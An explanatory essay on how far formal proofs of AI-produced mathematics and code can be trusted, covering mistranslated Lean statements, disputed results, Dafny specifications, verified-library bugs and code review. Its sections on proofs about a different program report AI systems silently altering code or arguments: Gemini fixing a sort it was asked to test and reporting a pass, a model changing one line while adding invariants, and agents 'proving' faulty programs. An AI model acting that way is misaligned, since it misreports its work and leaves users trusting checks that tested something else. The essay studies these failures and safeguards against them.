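The last line resembles Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that xᵏ + yᵏ never equals zᵏ when x, y, z and k are natural numbers and k is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Requiring x and y to be greater than 0 would fix it. Lean accepts the definition because people need to be able to state false claims as well as true ones.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake is more dangerous if it leaves a statement that is true but isn't the one people wanted. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates this with the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Its faulty version adds the assumption that the prime p equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no number, and Lean accepts a short proof of it.

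Default values can also change what a statement means. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib sets log 0 and x/0 equal to 0. For positive x, the square root of x equals exp(½ log x). At x = 0, this formula gives exp(0) = 1 in Mathlib, although the square root of 0 is 0. A reader who doesn't know the convention could easily misread a formal statement that covers x = 0.

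### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that formal verification can only relate formal objects to one another. It can't establish that a formal object matches something informal, which in Fetzer's case was the behavior of a physical computer. El Louadi and Maher Kallel apply the argument to mathematics, where the informal thing is a question as mathematicians understand it from papers, seminars and examples.

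A program can check what a formal statement means only by comparing it with another formal statement, whose meaning must then be checked too. For example, to confirm that the Lean theorem that no coprime a and b satisfy a² = 2b² expresses the irrationality of √2, a program needs a second formal statement. Mathlib's definitions supply one, and a proof assistant can prove the two equivalent. But somebody then has to judge whether Mathlib's "irrational" means what mathematicians mean by the word. A third formal version would raise the same question, so the chain ends only when a person judges that some formal statement means the right thing. El Louadi concludes that no tool can make this judgment, and that a tool that claimed to would be "making a category error".

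The regress shows that no proof can replace the last judgment, but that judgment doesn't have to be difficult, and machines can make it easier. Proving the two statements about √2 equivalent lets a reader judge definitions that many people have read and used instead of an unfamiliar formula. A program can also work out consequences that are easier to judge than the statement. For example, someone who learns that the Fermat definition fails when x, y and z are all 0 can see the mistake without knowing Lean.

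The argument also doesn't show that only a human can judge well whether a formal statement matches a conjecture. A person recognizes the match rather than deriving it, and an AI system might learn to recognize it just as reliably. How well current systems do this has to be measured. People have one kind of authority that a machine lacks, because what a conjecture means depends on how mathematicians use it.

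El Louadi points out that anyone who checked a written proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and so would probably notice if the theorem made no sense. A kernel doesn't provide that incidental check, so somebody now has to read the statement separately, without learning a new technique along the way.

### How much there is to read

Fermat's Last Theorem, Miranda's example of a short statement with a long proof, involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so it can be stated in a few lines of Lean. Other theorems take far more lines to state.

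| Formal statement | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A few lines |
| OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture | 223 lines, with 22 new definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines |

The last two figures come from Xena. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs so much code because Mathlib doesn't yet have some of the concepts in it. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups. All but 26 belong to infinite families, and Mathlib lacks definitions for most of those 26, which are called sporadic. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification that uses an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, but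 only about 5,600 lines contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. At ten seconds a line, those would take about two working days to read. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

El Louadi found that the statements in OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 introduce 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorems. A reader has to compare each new definition with the standard one, so the results are harder to read than they first appear from the 379-to-1 ratio of proof to statement. The file on spherical codes (arrangements of points on a sphere) has 60 new definitions for four theorems, while the file on a problem in Ramsey theory has only three new definitions. The count doesn't show how many of the 218 already had an equivalent in Mathlib, so some may have been unavoidable.

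The first thing to check in OpenAI's October release is whether the Lean code states the right theorem. One of the roughly 38 formalized papers whose code doesn't state the main result claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations.

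### Six kinds of mismatch

El Louadi lists six ways a formal statement can differ in meaning from the informal one. The list is meant as a checklist for readers, not a record of known errors.

1. **A quantifier in the wrong place.** Thomas Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. N. Scharf noticed in 2017 that c could depend on the packing, whereas one constant should work for all packings. The difference is like that between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother". It does little harm here, because c/r shrinks to nothing as r grows in either version, and the conjecture about each packing still follows.
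2. **A substitute for the original claim.** Density is normally a limit over larger and larger regions. Hales's project instead formalized a claim about finite containers with an error term. Hales said so openly, but a reader still has to work out that the usual claim follows.
3. **A private definition of a standard term.** OpenAI's 218 definitions are the main example. Many people have used and tested Mathlib's definitions, but a new one may have had no human readers.
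4. **A narrower range of objects.** Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes, to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. One of OpenAI's definitions involves a group acting on Hilbert spaces (a kind of possibly infinite-dimensional space), but considers only spaces in the same universe as the group. This seems harmless, because any violation in a larger space would also occur in a part of it small enough to fit in that universe. A reader still has to notice the restriction and think it through.
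5. **A condition that holds only formally.** The statement includes the right condition and the proof establishes it, but somebody doubts that the constructed object is of the intended kind. El Louadi puts the dispute over Connes's conjecture here.
6. **An unusual encoding.** OpenAI's result on the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target, says that the problem is hard to solve. The file contains its own definitions of a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) and of the complexity class NP. If those definitions are wrong, the theorem tells us nothing about real computational difficulty, and some encryption schemes depend on that difficulty.

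### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Connes's rigidity conjecture concerns infinite groups that satisfy two conditions. Every element x except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form gxg⁻¹, and the group must satisfy a technical condition called property (T). Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its von Neumann algebra. The conjecture is that two such groups must be the same if their von Neumann algebras are the same. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample with a Lean proof.

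Within a day someone published a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups fail the condition on conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others found what looked like a mistake in the critique's group theory. The critique appeared to be machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people tried to settle the matter by asking language models which side was right. By August 28, when El Louadi's account ends, at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples from different laboratories were circulating, but no specialist had read OpenAI's 223-line statement and publicly explained what it meant.

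El Louadi takes no side on the mathematics, but argues that the critique raises a question a reader can't settle from the statement alone. According to the critique, OpenAI's argument for the condition on conjugates applies to a different kind of group from the one OpenAI constructs. But El Louadi reports that the formal statement includes this condition, with its standard definition. In that case, the kernel would have rejected a proof for groups that don't meet the condition, regardless of the argument.

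That leaves only a few ways for the critic to be right about anything. The written paper might contain a mistake that the Lean proof avoids. The kernel might have a fault, which readers had good reason to consider a few days after the Collatz "disproof". Or another of the file's 22 definitions might be wrong, which is the only one of these faults that would make the formal statement unfaithful. A specialist in von Neumann algebras who also knows Lean could check the definitions by reading the 223 lines, which El Louadi says would take an afternoon, though judging them might take days.

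The case is therefore better evidence for El Louadi's claim that qualified readers are scarce than for the fifth item on the checklist. If any one of the other counterexamples is correct, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction fails.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. De Domenico (2026) reports in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* that OpenAI said this settles cases C and D of the official prize problem. Those cases allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so anyone comparing the Lean statement with the problem has to look for that force. The release consisted of a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. Soon afterward, Gamburd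 (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. Given a function F, one lemma finds the function u whose derivative in a certain direction is F, and bounds the size of u. To control the first m derivatives of u, the paper needs bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version needs bounds on the first m + 5 because it sums a different series, so its result is weaker than the paper's.

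A second mismatch is in the bound on a term that contains the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument. It is hard to say which bound is stronger.

In an example of this from the same article, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because this product is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). When success means only that Lean accepts the result, the model can repair a bad argument or replace a good one, and the user may never find out.

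These examples show that the formal proof isn't a translation of the written one. They don't show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that. They also don't cast doubt on the theorem, since the article says the Lean code shows it is correct. To find out whether blow-up can occur, a mathematician needs to compare only the final Lean statement with the official problem and can ignore both lemmas. But anyone who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives elsewhere has to check the written proof, because Lean has verified only the version with m + 5.

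OpenAI could reasonably reply that it describes the code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, without claiming that the code follows the same arguments. But a reader could easily assume that a paper published with Lean code has itself been checked, so the warning is useful. Bastounis and colleagues are right that the written proof still needs ordinary refereeing.

### An argument that no translator can always be faithful

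Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomial equations, each containing a parameter n. For one equation, the book defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if N exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no N, so r is undefined and the remark is meaningless. No program can decide, for every equation on a suitable list, which case holds, even if it can look up whether any given program eventually stops.

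Lean won't detect the problem. Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so no N exists. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

The example is a good warning about default values, but the general conclusion is much too strong for practical purposes. It rules out a translator that gets every possible text right, and as far as anyone knows, people can't meet that standard either. The translator can also avoid deciding whether N exists by writing "if N exists, then…" and telling the reader that the book never proved it. Mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and where they haven't, a human translator would also have to stop and ask.

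The article also contains some evidence that AI systems can help. When its authors told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it explained the mismatch between m + 4 and m + 5 in under four minutes, with references to both texts. The authors then had to confirm this by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. An AI system that points to a specific discrepancy is useful even if nobody trusts its verdict, because a person can look up the two passages.

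### How often the translations are wrong

Few error rates have been measured. One comes from a single book in Meta's flawed attempt to formalize 26 textbooks. Meta reported that it had formalized 56 percent of the book's target statements. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined the project, couldn't find a single statement in that book without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0 percent. Another critic, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the roughly 60 percent the system had proved was exactly the part Mathlib already contained. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

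These are critics' counts from an online discussion, and newer systems do much better. In a later count, 38 of OpenAI's 290 cases, about 13 percent, were incomplete because they left out the main theorem, which isn't the same as mistranslating it. Neither project shows how likely a current model is to mistranslate a given theorem.

Benchmarks only partly solve the problem. Researchers can score a system on pairs of informal and formal statements, but El Louadi points out that people chose those pairs, so a good score shows agreement with past human judgments. The score is useful evidence about the system, but it can't certify a new statement. There are also far more new statements than people could read. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof formalized about a million competition problems for training. A mistranslation does less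 damage in training than in a published theorem, since the mistranslated problem may still be a usable exercise.

### Tests for definitions

One way to check a definition is to prove simple facts about it. In one of the trick files Sonny designed, 1 counts as a prime number. Asking for a proof that 1 is not prime would have exposed the flaw at once. Good tests also include things the definition should exclude, because a definition that everything satisfies would pass every positive example.

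Some tests can prove that a definition is right. For example, the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If somebody proves in Lean that the group defined under that name in Tau Ceti is simple and has 7,920 elements, the definition must be right, however strange the code looks. A reader needs to understand only Mathlib's definitions of "simple" and "number of elements". Similarly, a proof that a private definition is equivalent to Mathlib's lets readers skip the private one.

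Proving a hard theorem can help test whether its formal statement is correct. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is correct. If the definition of one sporadic group had described some other group, the list would probably have been missing a simple group, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this test catches only mistakes that make a theorem false. If a faulty definition on the list covered far too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake. The formal Hodge conjecture hasn't had even this test, because it has no proof.

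Vetted libraries reduce how much people need to test. Buzzard trusts Mathlib because human experts check it carefully. This checking takes time, which is why Tau Ceti has definitions that Mathlib still lacks. A mistake in a shared definition would affect every theorem that uses it, though someone is more likely to notice a wrong result when many people use the definition.

Back-translation is an easier check that requires no knowledge of Lean. An AI system turns the formal statement back into prose, and a mathematician compares it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the second translation may also be unfaithful. For example, a system that writes "log x" for Mathlib's logarithm hides the fact that log 0 is 0. A system that has seen the original theorem may also repeat it, so it makes sense to use a separate system for the back-translation and show it only the Lean code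 and the definitions behind it. Back-translation can expose a wrong statement, but a match is weaker evidence than a test theorem that Lean has checked.

El Louadi also proposes that journals name the person who compared the formal statement with the informal one, and proposes grading results by how far this comparison has gone. At the lowest level, only a kernel has checked the proof. At the second, the authors have separated the statements so that others can read them. At the third, a named expert has read the statement. At the top level, someone has argued in print that it matches the original question. OpenAI's August results reached the second level. El Louadi places the digested version of the unit-distance disproof at the top.

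## What it means for a program to be proved correct

Proving a program correct means proving a theorem about what it does. Someone first has to write the program's specification, which consists of a precondition that the input must meet and a postcondition that the output must then meet. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n in a loop. The precondition is that n is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. Without the precondition, the theorem would be false. If n is −2, the loop never runs and the program returns 0, but the formula gives 1.

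### A sorting program and its proof

That example is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. So is the following program, which takes the numbers in a list `s` one at a time and inserts each where it belongs in a new list `r`:

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
{
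  r := [];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |s|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |s|
    invariant forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
    invariant multiset(r) == multiset(s[..n])
  {
    var k := |r|;
    while k > 0 && r[k-1] > s[n]
      invariant 0 <= k <= |r|
      invariant forall i :: k <= i < |r| ==> r[i] > s[n]
    {
      k := k - 1;
    }
    assert r == r[..k] + r[k..];
    assert s[..n+1] == s[..n] + [s[n]];
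    r := r[..k] + [s[n]] + r[k..];
    n := n + 1;
  }
  assert s[..n] == s;
}
```

- The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The first requires `r` to be in order. The second requires `r` to contain the same numbers as `s`, each the same number of times. There is no precondition, because the program works for any list.
- The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, statements that are true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. The main ones are that `r` is in order and that it contains exactly the first n numbers of `s`, written `s[..n]`.
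- The `assert` lines are hints. They state simple facts about lists that the verifier might not think to use.

Given [3, 1, 2], the program builds [3], then [1, 3], then [1, 2, 3]. To show that it works for every list, Dafny has to confirm four things:

1. **The invariants are true at the start.** `r` is empty and n is 0, so `r` is in order and contains the first 0 numbers of `s`.
2. **Each pass keeps them true.** The inner loop moves k to the left past every number in `r` that is larger than the new one. When it stops, everything from position k onward is larger than the new number. Everything before position k is no larger, because `r` is in order and the inner loop stopped there. Inserting the new number at position k therefore leaves `r` in order, with one more number from `s` in it.
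3. **They imply the postcondition at the end.** When the outer loop ends, n equals the length of `s`, so the first n numbers are the whole list.
4. **Both loops end.** Each pass of the outer loop brings n closer to the length of `s`, and each pass of the inner loop brings k closer to 0.

This is a proof by induction on the number of passes. Dafny turns the claims into formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove such formulas automatically. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, works in much the same way. The solver usually can't guess the invariants, so a person or an AI system has to supply them. In Lean, the claims become theorems, and the kernel checks their proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, but checking a Verus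 result requires Verus itself.

The second `ensures` line is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list is in order. The line also has to require that each number appear as many times in `r` as in `s`, since otherwise [1, 2] would be a correct answer for [2, 2, 1].

### What the specification leaves out

The specification does not limit running time or memory. A program that tried every possible order until it found a sorted one would also meet the specification, even though a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. By default, Dafny also allows the program to print the list, which would be a problem if the numbers were confidential, such as salaries.

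To measure the effect of such omissions, Breen and colleagues had their AI system write Dafny programs for competition problems, then ran the verified ones against the problems' original tests.

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 of 100 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 of 100 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the verified programs gave a wrong answer, which is good evidence that the specifications described the correct answers. Some of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python, and some from programs that were easy to verify but inefficient.

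A specification can include running time. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) describes a verified insertion sort whose specification also limits the number of comparisons to n(n − 1)/2 for a list of n numbers. The program counts them with a variable that exists only in the proof, so counting doesn't slow the program down.

### Tests, types, model checking and proof

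A proof is one of several ways to check a program, and each rules out different mistakes. A type records what kind of data a program accepts and returns. A model checker explores every state a system can reach, if there are few enough, or every run up to a chosen length.

| Method | What it rules out for a sorting program | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Wrong results on the lists someone tried | Wrong results on any other list |
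| Types | Returning text instead of a list of numbers | Any wrong list of numbers |
| Model checking up to a bound | Wrong results on every list within the bound | Mistakes that only occur on longer lists |
| Proof | Any violation of the specification, on any list | Anything the specification leaves out |

*Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. But a failed test is more informative than a failed proof. A program that fails a valid test has a bug, whereas if the verifier Dafny fails to prove a program correct, the program may still be correct and the proof may only need a better invariant.

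In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) requires a proof before calling a program wrong. For example, suppose a program should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average, but a faulty version adds 1 only once, to the total. For the list [0, 0], the faulty version returns 1/2 instead of 1, and Dafny can prove that this result violates the specification.

### Programs without an agreed statement

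Most software has no statement of what to prove about it, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem was stated long before anyone could prove it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops any number that occurred twice. Both are easy to specify, but only the user can say which is right.

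Larger requests leave much more undecided. According to Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), someone who asks an AI system to "fix the authentication bug" hasn't told it which security properties to preserve or which attacks to expect. *How to solve secure program synthesis* notes that "secure" could mean that attackers can't inject database commands, or that nobody can spend the same money twice. A proof that a program has one of these properties doesn't show that it has the other.

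The statement being proved also changes over time. A mathematician can't repair a broken proof by changing the theorem, but Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, observe that many ordinary changes to software change its specification. They also note that the specification for a program that controls physical equipment may have to describe how that equipment behaves, such as how temperatures vary in a nuclear reactor. A more detailed description gives a more specific guarantee but gives people more to review, and engineers may not fully know how the equipment behaves. This is a practical form of Fetzer's objection that no proof can connect a formal object to a physical one.

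These problems limit how far people can hope to read specifications instead of code, an approach Miranda sums up as "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." This approach works best when the result is easier to describe than to compute. Sorting is one example. Another is compression, where a short theorem states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

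Other specifications are much closer in length to the code:

- The developers of the operating-system core seL4 reported in 2009 that their most abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, for 8,700 lines of C.
- Serbanuta and colleagues show a Rust program that reverses the digits of an integer. In abridged form the program has about 11 lines and its specification about 25. The specification also reverses the digits one at a time, though it uses numbers of unlimited size, which makes overflow easier to handle.
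- *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a proof that a processor which rearranges instructions still behaves as its simpler official description allows. AI agents wrote most of the proof, but its authors reviewed roughly 500 lines of generated definitions by hand.

The specification of the digit-reversing program describes nearly the same algorithm as the code, so reading it instead of the code saves little work. The proof still helps because it checks the two against each other. The processor's 500 lines of definitions are far shorter than its design and proof, so reading only the definitions saves a great deal of work.

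### Testing a specification

People can test a specification before they have a program to go with it. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, starts from a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and proceeds in two steps:

1. Check that the specification accepts every correct output.
2. Alter the outputs slightly, and measure what fraction of the wrong ones the specification rejects.

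One problem in the study was to find the numbers that two lists share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every number in the result be in both lists and that no number appear twice. Human reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but it also accepted the incomplete answers [4] and [5], and it scored only 0.6. Even an empty list would meet it. A correct specification must also require that every shared number be in the result.

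Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of 153 specifications and mostly agreed with the reviewers. It exposed at least two more "strong" specifications that were too weak. It also found copying mistakes in the examples, such as 25 for the cube of 5. However, the method depends on the quality of the examples. Some problems also have several correct outputs, so an altered output isn't always wrong.

Swamy and Lahiri's method also uses examples, but requires a proof about each one. For their insertion sort, the test was to prove from the specification that sorting [3, 1, 2] must give [1, 2, 3]. If the specification were too weak, this proof would be impossible, even if the program sorted the list perfectly. AI agents had already verified 52 algorithms from a well-known textbook. When agents wrote such tests for these algorithms, they found notable gaps in eight specifications. One, for a table that stores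 data, allowed the program to report that the table was full every time someone tried to add an entry, even if the table was empty.

Swamy and Lahiri think it is too early to call the other 44 specifications precise, because the tests were small. They also warn that an agent writing both the specification and the tests could fit one to the other, although they hadn't seen this happen.

Small examples can also help people who don't read formal languages. The system TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the user for the correct output. For instance, the user might have to decide whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. In a study of 15 professional developers, summarized in Lahiri's *Intent Formalization*, the share of AI-written programs that participants judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. The study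 was small and used benchmark problems, but the gain was large.

### How well AI systems write verified code

Most benchmarks give the AI system a formal specification, so they measure how well it writes proofs, or programs with proofs, but not whether it understands a request. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the best model in 2024 could restore the missing annotations in 68 percent of the 782 Dafny programs in DafnyBench. Breen and colleagues reached 92.7 percent in June 2026.

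Models found it harder to write the program as well as the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported that 82 percent of problems in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean were solved by at least one model. The best single model solved only 17.9 percent in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

The largest change came during 2026, on a set of about 1,000 competition problems in Rust. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) reported that the best model could write a correct program for 97.51 percent of the problems but could prove a given program correct for only 13.82 percent. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had translated the specifications and programs into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. On a sample of ten theorems,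 Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, proved none of those it tried, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at most settings.

Some of this gain came from feedback. The May figure counts only first attempts. The October agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, though none needed more than seven. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten.

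Proofs are therefore no longer the main obstacle on problems of this size, at least when somebody supplies the specification. In May, the best model wrote acceptable specifications for only 57.16 percent of the VeriContest problems. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

A high verification rate can also mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of its programs for one set of simple problems, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the program would finish without crashing. The earlier system's examples had no postconditions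 either, so Vempaty and colleagues blame how people report the results, not the system.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but between 11 and 15 percent of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. They illustrate how this can happen with a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 meets it.

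### Proofs about a different program

An AI system may change a program while proving it correct. Dougherty and von Hippel gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately flawed insertion sort and asked it to write a test for the program. Gemini wrote the test, but it also corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version, and reported that the test had passed. The result was accurate for the corrected program, but Gemini had been asked to test the original.

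*DafnyPro* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a model was supposed to add loop invariants to a program without changing it but replaced `b := a+1` with `b := a`. The altered line looks harmless, and someone reading only for the invariants could easily miss it.

Lahiri's *Neuro-Formal Verification* tested an AI agent with access to a verifier on 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones. The agent produced "proofs" for 98 percent of each group, so having a proof did not help distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. Lahiri then split the work into stages, such as translating the program and finding the proof, and kept the agent from changing the program or knowing the goal while translating. With Dafny, this version proved 70 percent of the correct programs and refuted 46 percent of the faulty ones. It gave no verdict on many of the others, but 92 percent of its verdicts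 were right.

When the program is already in the verifier's language, a simpler safeguard is to check that its text hasn't changed. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that came with even one changed character in the theorem or the generated code. A similar comparison would have caught the altered line in the DafnyPro example. Comparing text can't show that the translation from Rust to Lean was right, so they also ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the original's.

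### Faults around verified code

Even a correct proof about the right program covers only part of the software that people run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using an AI agent to look for faults in the verified version of zlib. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would have no indication that the code was verified. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in its own code.

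It did find two faults elsewhere. One was the April memory fault in Lean's runtime. The other was in the part of the zlib port that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The experiment is good evidence that the proofs worked, but correct compression code did not keep the program from crashing.

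Such gaps led to a public dispute in February 2026 about libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, reported several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the firm objected that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". One of the most serious faults was in a related library, where a message counter could return to zero. Messages would then reuse values that must never repeat, which could let an attacker read or forge messages.

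Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied that the guarantees apply only to the verified modules and that nobody had found a bug in those. His paper *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) attributes two of the reported faults to unverified code. It also describes HACL*, an older library whose 245,000 lines of verified code in the language F* generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. In nine years, the library's developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified code around the verified part.

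Within days, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported three mistakes in the proofs and specifications of libcrux. ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen.) One was a rounding mistake. To round a fraction to the nearest whole number using integer division, a program first adds half of the denominator. In one formula the denominator is 3,329, so the right amount to add is 1,664. Someone had also used 1,664 in a second formula, where the denominator is a power of two. As a result, when the denominator was 2, the specification turned a compressed 0 into 832 instead of 0.

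The running code used the correct formula, so it did not match the specification. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but the project's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them. A third mistake, a lemma which stated that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, went undetected for the same reason. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed both parts as fully verified.

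Bhargavan is right that a fault in unverified code doesn't count against a proof about other code, and the specification mistakes that Symbolic Software found didn't make the running code wrong. But users could not rely on the distinction between verified and unverified modules when the documentation listed unchecked proofs as complete. Symbolic Software has the better case on that point, whether or not its other criticisms are fair. The rewritten version of Kobeissi (2026), a Symbolic Software paper from February, counts thirteen bugs, at least four of them in code that Cryspen described as verified. Cryspen fixed two further faults in running code in March, and now promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

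## How well people review code written by machines

Most programs have no formal proof, and even a proved program usually has unproved code around it. The main safeguard for unproved code is review by a person. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes modern code review as informal, iterative and supported by software tools. On GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, a change awaiting review is called a pull request.

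Testing shows what a program does on the inputs somebody tried. Reviewers can run tests too, but by reading the code they can also find a case that nobody thought to test, or code that the next programmer will struggle to change. Reviewers don't have to understand the whole program. For example, someone can confirm that a new function handles an empty list correctly without knowing why the program needs the function.

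### What reviewers find by reading

In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described a much more formal kind of review called inspection. A small team studied the code, then met to go through it, led by a moderator. Later research supported reading slowly. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk reported that programmers who reviewed code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of its defects. At that pace a 1,000-line change takes at least five hours to review, while an AI system can write one in minutes. Reviewers also do better on small changes than on large ones.

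Most problems that reviewers raise don't affect what the program does. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an older classification in which 77 percent of the problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and 23 percent concerned the program's behavior. These are shares of what reviewers found, so they don't show how many bugs the reviewers missed.

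*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who considered most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The exceptions were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases. These are hard to see because code that solves the wrong problem can look sensible, and an omission leaves no faulty line to notice.

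### Judging plausible code

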